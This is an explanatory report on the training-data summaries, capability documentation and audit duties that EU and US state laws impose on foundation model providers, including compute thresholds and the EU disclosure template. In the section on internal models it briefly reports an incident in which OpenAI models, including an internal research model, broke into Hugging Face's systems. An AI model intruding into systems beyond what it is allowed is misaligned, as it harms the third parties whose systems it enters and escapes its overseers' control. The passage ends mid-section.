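# Training-data summaries, capability documentation and independent audits for foundation model providers

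## Background: the three duties and the laws that impose them

Training-data summaries, capability documentation and independent audits are three duties that recent laws in the European Union and the United States place on companies that develop foundation models, the large AI models behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. A training-data summary is a public description of the material a company used to train a model. Capability documentation records what the model can do, how the company tested it and what dangers the tests revealed. In an independent audit, an outside party checks the company's models, claims or practices against a stated standard. The first of these laws began to apply in August 2025, and the first compulsory yearly audits begin in 2028.

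### How a company trains a foundation model

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the RAISE Act amendments published by the New York State Senate define a foundation model in the same words, as a model "trained on a broad data set", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. EU law uses the term general-purpose AI model for much the same thing. The provider, called the developer in the American statutes, is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, and a downstream developer is a company that builds its own product on someone else's model.

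A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the process that sets them.

Training a foundation model starts with pretraining. For a text model, the provider gathers an enormous amount of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The software adjusts every weight in the model slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this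 over what may be trillions of tokens. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, which several laws use as a threshold for deciding which models they cover.

Pretraining produces a model that can continue text but does not yet answer questions well. In fine-tuning, the provider trains it further on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as questions paired with good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a simple check, such as whether a computer program runs, or a second model that imitates human preferences. Providers can use synthetic data, which is material generated by an AI model, at any of these stages.

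Training data covers more than web pages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes among its possible sources public datasets, web crawling, licensed material, user activity, newly commissioned human work and synthetic data. A description that covers only the crawled web text may be accurate and still leave out much of what shaped the model.

### Why outsiders cannot read the data or the abilities off the model

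A model's weights contain no list of the documents it was trained on. Each document changes many weights by tiny amounts, later documents change the same weights again, and the file doesn't record which document caused which change. Models can still repeat some passages from their training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites earlier work that recovered training examples, some containing personal information, from models' outputs. If a model repeats a long passage word for word, that is good evidence that the passage was in its training data, but failing to extract a passage is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

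Providers that let anyone download a model's weights may still disclose little about its training data. Islam and Zaman read the official documents for 41 model releases and scored them on 24 criteria about pretraining. Of the 27 releases with open weights but limited access to other materials, 23 gave the size of the training data, but only five adequately explained how the provider had acquired it, and none adequately broke it down by subject area. Even a provider that names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source has not disclosed which pages it kept or how it processed them. In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Fuller disclosure is possible, since all fourteen releases that Islam and Zaman class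 as open source or reproducible met the criteria for training code and for data that others could replicate.

Providers have to discover a model's abilities by testing, because those abilities come out of training and are not written in by engineers. The results depend on the prompts, tools and number of attempts the tester allows, and on the training data. If the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the pretraining text, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Readers therefore need to know something about the training data to interpret a claim about capability. But none of the 13 companies Wan and colleagues assessed adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests, and none of Islam and Zaman's 41 entries met the same criterion.

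### Who is meant to use the disclosures

The European Commission, which wrote the mandatory form for the EU's training-data summary, says the summary is for parties with legitimate interests under Union law. Copyright holders come first, and are supposed to use it to judge what kinds of content a provider used and whether the provider met the legal conditions for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works. The summary is also for people whose personal data may have gone into a model. Providers must state in it whether they trained on users' interactions with their services, but they need not disclose any personal information, and the Commission refers readers to providers' privacy statements for more. The Commission also names consumer protection, non-discrimination and freedom of science among the rights at stake, so the summary's audience also includes consumer groups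 and researchers.

Hospitals and software firms that build on a model need capability documentation to know where it fails. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, points out that without adequate documentation, the work of assessing risk moves from the provider to the institution that adopts the model. Regulators in New York and Illinois are concerned instead with catastrophic risk, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon. Large developers there must publish reports and also send officials confidential summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models.

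An audit is for readers who cannot check any of this themselves. In Illinois, the developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

### From voluntary proposals to law

Researchers first suggested these documents. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first appeared in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a data sheet. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a short companion document for trained models, setting out intended uses and test results, including results for different groups of people. Providers adopted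 model cards more readily than datasheets. Many now publish a model card or a longer system card with a major release, and the New York and Illinois statutes accept such a card as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

In the findings of the amended New York act, the legislature accepted that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but it went beyond voluntary practice because it found that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient". The table shows what each law added and when.

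| Law | Training data | Capabilities and risks | Independent audit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Public summary on the Commission's Template | Technical documentation for regulators; information for downstream developers | No | 2 August 2025 (summaries for older models by 2 August 2027) |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | No further public summary | Model evaluations, risk assessment, incident reports | No yearly audit | 2 August 2025 |
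| California AB 2013 | Public documentation with a high-level summary of datasets | No | No | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | No | Safety framework and transparency reports | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Safety framework and transparency reports | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Transparency reports; safety framework from 1 January 2028 | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

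The EU duty to publish a summary has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office, the Commission department responsible for foundation models, could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the Illinois act takes effect, with some obligations following a year later. The statute sets no later date for the transparency report, so on a plain reading the report is due a year before the framework that its risk summaries are supposed to draw on.

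Of the laws in the table, only the EU's and AB 2013 require a public account of training data. The other three state laws address catastrophic risk. DLA Piper (2026) finds them very similar in scope and substance, with the Illinois audit requirement as the prominent exception. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes that requirement as a move away from relying solely on documents that developers write about themselves. None of the laws in the table requires a yearly independent audit of a training-data summary.

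### What providers disclosed without being compelled

The most systematic record of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. It gives companies one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators they satisfy. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that went into a model (data, computing power and labour), 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its distribution and use. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient answer.

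For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the team collected public information itself and used an AI agent to search for anything it had missed. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into answering.

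The mean score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the weakest areas. On the five indicators about the properties of the data, such as its size and mix of languages, companies earned 15% of the available points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Twelve companies published capability test results for their flagship models, but only two of them, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts others would need to repeat the tests. Only five companies named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks.

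The fall from 58 to 40.69 partly reflects changes to the Index itself, so it is not a clean measurement of declining openness. Wan and colleagues changed most of the indicators between the two editions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine stayed the same. They deliberately made several stricter. The four companies that the Index scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) all did badly. Without them the 2025 mean would be about 49, so their arrival accounts for roughly half of the drop.

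Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The share of contacted companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

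Islam and Zaman's study applies one fixed set of criteria, drawn from the 2025 Index, to successive releases. Across 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Meta's Llama family went from 10 points out of 24 to 6 and then to 8. The first Llama report named its data sources and gave the proportion of each, while the later reports gave only broad descriptions or categories. The counts do not give an industry-wide rate, because the sample was selected and some releases are branches of a family more than true successors. But they make it hard to attribute the Index's decline entirely to its new questions.

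Wan and colleagues suggest that companies withhold information about inputs because copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data and because they see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. Yet IBM earned every point available in this part of the Index while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so companies still have considerable choice about what to disclose despite these pressures. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

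### What makes a duty enforceable

A legal duty to disclose does not by itself ensure that anyone can check what a provider discloses. A regulator can enforce the duty only if someone has defined its terms, specified the units to report in, and set a test that would show a disclosure to be wrong.

Vague terms are the most visible problem. AB 2013 requires "high-level" information about training data, but Conventus Law points out that the act neither defines the phrase nor provides a compliance mechanism. New York had the same problem before its law took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE bill in December 2025, she objected in her memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 brought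 the text into line with California's SB 53. The Index's older criteria also let a company earn a point by describing a model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". To earn it under the 2025 edition, the company must name the specific capabilities it optimised.

Even providers who want to be open have trouble with units. Some of the reports that Islam and Zaman read gave the hours of processor time or an overall computing budget, but not how the figure was calculated or which stage of training it covered. Only two of the 41 entries met the criterion for compute used in the final training run. Nobody outside the company can reproduce a benchmark score published without its prompts and code, so a regulator would struggle to prove it false. How far do the laws in the table settle these matters, and what can an outsider still check where they don't?

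## Which models and companies the duties cover

Most of these laws use training compute to decide which companies have duties. The thresholds range from 10^23 operations, in the European Commission's working test for a general-purpose AI model, to 10^26 in the three American laws on catastrophic risk. California's AB 2013 has no size test. A company may therefore have to describe its training data publicly in both Europe and California without having any duties under the laws on catastrophic risk.

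### Models and providers in EU law

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. It sets no numerical threshold, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn a text prompt into images or video.

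The compute threshold is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The guidelines don't bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

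The Commission's earlier working paper had suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its reference models, which universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The final guidelines work through eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters (weights). Training compute depends on both model size and the amount of data, so the Act can cover a smaller model but not a larger one. One model in the guidelines has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and its 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP puts it above the threshold. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens, and its 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP leaves it below.

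The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether paid or free. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A download, a paid programming interface and a chatbot on a website all count, wherever the company has its offices. If a developer outside the EU supplies a model to a firm that builds it into a product for sale in the EU, the developer is still the provider. If the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the firm selling the product becomes the provider instead.

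### Systemic risk and the American thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must then meet the Article 55 duties of evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the threshold is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

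A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies budget their computing before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts. A provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it cannot base that argument on safeguards it has added or plans to add. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

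California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, shows two tiers of duty. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk from its models. Only a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments.

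New York's current definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), use the same two figures. So does the Illinois General Assembly's bill text, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the Illinois act's thresholds are materially identical to the other two states'. Some older notes on New York give different numbers because the legislature replaced the original text in 2026. The first version defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this spending test with the $500 million revenue test.

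AB 2013, by contrast, applies whenever a developer makes a generative AI system or service publicly available to Californians, according to the legislative digest of SB 53 on the website of the news organisation CalMatters. A start-up with a small chatbot must therefore provide the same documentation as OpenAI.

| Law | Models covered | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose models, normally above 10^23 FLOP | Any provider placing the model on the EU market |
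| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Models presumed to have high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | The same, with no revenue test |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | All frontier developers for basic reports; those with revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| AB 2013 | Generative AI publicly available to Californians and released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022 | Any developer |

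As of July 2026, only a handful of models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), which cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### A worked example

For a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

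training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six counts about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore uses 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 63 times the Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model, so the provider must provide a training-data summary. It is below 10^25, so the model is not presumed to pose systemic risk, and it is about a sixteenth of the American threshold. Training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens would exceed 10^25 FLOP.

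Providers can instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

If another company fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, it uses 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.7% of the original compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For this model, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

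The result can change if the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it. The guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. In the example, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10^22, and the same fine-tuning run, at 4.2 × 10^22, exceeds it. A company could therefore become a provider because the original developer kept its figures secret. This is a real possibility because Islam and Zaman found that few providers adequately disclosed their training compute.

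A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the Article 55 duties.

The American frontier laws have no one-third rule, and their definitions don't settle whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. Their compute total also includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. On its own, this provision could make every lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model a new frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power a person has used or intends to use, which suggests that the company counts only its own compute.

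### What the compute count misses

The formula works better for pretraining than for some newer methods. In reinforcement learning and synthetic-data generation, a model may produce far more text than the provider trains on. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the 70-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens and the provider trains on the best 100 billion, the generation takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, over three times as much as the training.

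When testing whether a model has systemic risk, the Commission counts all the compute used to generate synthetic data, including discarded samples, as long as the data are not publicly accessible. It excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell them from other public text. It also excludes the compute for training reward models, the graders used in reinforcement learning. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines use a narrower measure, the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and it is unclear how much data generation that includes. The same project can therefore have two different compute totals.

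Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, is a more serious gap. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model, so the smaller one can have similar capabilities but a much lower official compute total. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models if they cost more than $5 million in compute, but the current definitions have no such clause.

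All the thresholds also exclude the compute used to run a model after training. A provider can often improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts, so two products with the same training compute may differ considerably in what they can do.

### Internal models and open weights

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) uses the incident to argue that companies cannot assume the AI Act excludes models they never release.

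The Commission's guidelines support that view in part. They treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that helps staff develop the next model is a harder case, because it could be essential to a future product or could simply be research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use. It also considers several objections to them, the main one based on the Act's complicated exception for scientific research and development.

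SB 53 explicitly covers internal use but requires little public disclosure about it. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a frontier model available to a third party. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. AB 2013 doesn't cover internal models because it applies only to models made available to the public.

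The EU exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and downstream developers, unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence that bans commercial use or limits the number of users does not qualify. Exempt providers must still publish a training-data summary because, as the Commission points out, an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data.

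Most companies that fine-tune these models will stay below the one-third compute threshold and won't need to provide a summary, so the EU rules don't require anyone to describe the added data. The guidelines also compare each modification with the original model and state no method for adding up small changes made by successive companies. AB 2013 could cover some of these modified models, since a substantial modification can trigger its duty regardless of how much compute was used.

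### Families and versions

Even when a law clearly covers a provider, it may be unclear how many documents the provider must produce. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run, and treats anything the same provider later does to it as part of the same model. But companies often sell several versions under different names. The Commission's *General FAQ* on training-data summaries says that versions may share a summary if its content would be the same for each, and that the summary must list every model and version it covers. If the training data differ, each version needs its own summary, which can refer to the original model's and describe only the additional data. If a provider keeps training a released model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material.

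In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin reported finding a training-data summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. They suggest that OpenAI might not owe a separate summary for Sol if Luna is its base model. Under the Commission's rules, though, Luna's summary should name Sol if the content is identical, and Sol should have its own summary if the data differ. The lab's later tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, still lists Sol and a third version, Terra, as missing. The list is preliminary and OpenAI may have published something the researchers didn't find, but a copyright holder would probably struggle to find it too.

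Google uses a single summary for what it calls the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family". AIAL objects that the models differ significantly, including in how Google trained them, so readers can't tell which data went into which model. Anthropic and Mistral have published separate summaries for models in the same family, and AIAL found that these often show important technical and legal differences. Google's models may not differ in their data to the same extent, but the AI Office has reason to check whether one summary can accurately describe them all.

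The American frontier laws require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but Crowell & Moring point out that the Illinois act doesn't define "substantial". Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so in practice each company can choose its own criterion.

### The case for compute and the alternatives

The main advantage of compute is that a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. It also combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure. The Commission considers this figure reasonably straightforward for providers to calculate, but outsiders can rarely check it.

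Critics object that compute is a weak proxy for risk, and the Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The threshold can cover a large model with one harmless skill but miss a distilled model with many dangerous ones. It also goes out of date as training methods improve and budgets grow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the 10^25 threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, while work on the other criteria for systemic risk had lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

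Capability is closer than compute to what worries legislators. It is already the underlying legal test for systemic risk in the EU, where compute only creates a presumption. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists criteria the Commission can consider when it designates a model, including benchmark results, the size and quality of the dataset, and the model's reach in the EU market. But a provider can't test capability until it has a model, and the result depends heavily on how the tester runs the test.

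A revenue threshold is easier to verify and spares small firms the heavier duties, but revenue reflects a company's resources more than its model's danger. In California, a well-funded new company with few sales could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments. The state's legislature found that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A threshold based on the number of users would reflect how many people a fault could affect, but that number is unknown before release, and the threshold would not cover a model used only inside the company.

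Compute works best as a first filter, with a regulator able to add or exempt individual models, which is roughly how the EU uses it. SB 53 gives officials no comparable power to designate a model below 10^26 operations. Instead, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to change the definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early and easily a company can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify that.

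## What a training-data summary must contain

The AI Act requires a training-data summary to be "sufficiently detailed". Under Recital 107, an explanatory passage in the Act, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and providers may write it in narrative form. The Act leaves how much detail is sufficient to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which contains the form and the rules for filling it in. California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" and lists twelve topics, with very little instruction on how to address them.

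The EU summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not have to cover material that a model only looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on it.

### General information and size bands

In Section 1 of the Template, the provider identifies itself, the model and its versions, any earlier model that this one modifies, and the date the model went on the EU market. The provider then ticks the types of content in the training data ("modalities" in the Template) and chooses a size band for each.

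| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio, and separately video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

For text, the provider can instead give an approximate size in another unit. It also describes the kinds of content (such as fiction, scientific papers or source code), the languages covered and the date it last collected data.

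The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000, so providers with 2 billion and 9 trillion tokens tick the same box. The lowest band is nearly useless for language models. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, a model trained on a billion tokens would need almost 17 trillion parameters to reach the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP. Language models trained from scratch will therefore nearly always fall into the upper two bands, and readers will mainly learn whether the provider used more than 10 trillion tokens.

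### The list of sources

Section 2 covers where the data came from, and the amount of detail required depends on the source. A dataset here means "a single, pre-packaged collection of data".

**Public datasets** are collections that a third party has compiled and anyone can download for free. The provider must name and link to each "large" one. A dataset is large if its content in any one modality "exceeds 3% of the size of all publicly available datasets for that modality" used in training. The provider measures size after filtering and other pre-processing, and may not split a dataset to get below the threshold. It only has to describe smaller datasets in general terms.

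Because the threshold is relative, providers that use the most data can leave the largest datasets unnamed. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text can omit the name of a dataset with 250 billion tokens, since the 3% threshold is 300 billion. A provider that used 100 billion tokens must name any dataset above 3 billion. At most 33 datasets can exceed 3% in one modality, and a provider that used 40 of equal size would not have to name any of them.

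**Private datasets** need much less detail. A provider that has licensed data commercially from rightsholders or their representatives answers yes and ticks the modalities, without naming the licensor or giving a size. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements, but an author whose publisher or collecting society signed the deal may know nothing about it. For other private data, such as a collection from a data broker, the provider must give names only "if publicly known". It is unclear whether the public must know that the dataset exists or that this provider used it.

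**Crawled data** is material that the provider, or someone acting for it, collected from the web. The provider names its crawlers (the programs that fetch pages) and describes how they handle paywalls and instructions not to crawl a site. It also gives the collection period and the types of site crawled. Large providers must list "the top 10% of all domain names", ranked by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a site not on the list, but providers can refuse.

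The part of the form that requires providers to list domains excludes web pages they get from Common Crawl, because its snapshots count as public datasets. Two providers could therefore train on the same pages, and only the one that ran its own crawler would have to list any domains. Hugging Face puts the April 2024 Common Crawl snapshot alone at 2.7 billion pages.

**User data** includes conversations with the provider's AI models and material from its other services, such as email or social media. The provider states whether it used each kind and describes the services it drew on, but gives no quantities.

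**Synthetic data** covers training on another model's outputs, including distillation, but not using AI to caption, clean or label existing data. The provider must name the source model if it is on the market. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, the provider must describe the training data if it knows what that data was and rightsholders or others need the information. Without this second requirement, a provider could train an internal model on books, train its public model on the internal model's outputs and never disclose the books.

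**Other sources** include scanned books and human feedback or labels that the provider commissioned. The provider describes these in its own words.

### Opt-outs, illegal content and updates

Section 3 covers how the provider processed the data. EU copyright law lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving that right. The provider must describe how it respected opt-outs, including the technical protocols it honoured. It must also give a general description of how it kept out or removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. It doesn't have to explain how it selected data to improve the model's abilities.

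*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, objects to the general descriptions and argues that a company could comply by writing that it had used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". The Explanatory Notice requires providers to report accurately, comprehensively and in good faith, so the AI Office could object to such an answer. But the Template sets no minimum level of detail that the Office could cite.

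A provider must make the six-monthly update to its summary only if the new data "requires an update of the content of the Summary", and an earlier update only if the change is "materially significant". The wording is close to circular, and WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the thresholds for updates remain undefined. A sensible test would be whether any required answer has changed. Adding 500 billion tokens to a collection of 5 trillion would not change the size band, but the provider would have to name a new public dataset above the 3% threshold.

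### California's twelve topics

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), the summary that a developer posts on its website must cover at least:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, which may be in general ranges;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the datasets include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
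6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose;
10. the period of collection, and whether it is continuing;
11. the dates the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

The act defines training to include testing and validation, so it covers some data that the EU's summary leaves out. Goodwin (2025) reads "data" and "datasets" broadly to mean any item a developer uses to train the system. But the act never defines a data point. A developer that trained on a thousand novels could report a thousand data points or, if it counted tokens, more than 100 million. The developer can also choose its own ranges.

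According to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*, the bill's main sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to judge whether they have confidence in an AI system. A short general account might be enough for that. It would be much less useful to a photographer who wants to know whether a developer copied her website, because the act doesn't require developers to list domains or describe opt-outs.

California's AB 2013 is stricter than the EU rules about older systems. Developers had until the start of 2026 to document releases since January 2022. The EU gives providers of older models until August 2027 and allows them to explain gaps where the information is no longer available to them or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. AB 2013 has no such allowance. It does exempt systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

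AB 2013 does not set a penalty of its own or name an agency to enforce it, so enforcement would have to rely on another law. xAI has nevertheless challenged the act in court. In the EU, a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

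### What a token count measures

Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a provider has 36 trillion characters of text, a tokenizer that averages four characters per token gives 9 trillion tokens, which falls into the Template's middle band, while one that averages three gives 12 trillion, which falls into the highest. In *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), Open Future therefore asked the AI Office to require sizes in gigabytes and either a link to the tokenizer or a description of it. The final Template only invites providers to explain their tokenization in an optional comment.

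Web crawls collect many copies of the same text, and providers often remove the duplicates before training. The Template measures size after pre-processing, so a provider that collects 15 trillion tokens and removes 40% as duplicates should report 9 trillion.

The Template doesn't mention repeated passes over the same data. If a provider trains on 4 trillion tokens three times, the model processes 12 trillion. Estimating training compute requires the larger figure, but the Template seems to require the smaller one because it has providers measure the data before training starts. A reader who put the summary's figure into the compute formula would get a third of the true answer.

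### Which domains are in the top 10%

The rule on domain names has caused the most confusion. Two weeks after the Template came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether providers should work out the top 10% for each modality or for all content together, and how they should measure size. WilmerHale likewise asks whether size means file size, tokens or something else. "Top 10%" could also mean either a tenth of the domains by number or the biggest domains that together hold a tenth of the content.

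An invented crawl of 20 domains and 1,000 gigabytes shows how much depends on the reading.

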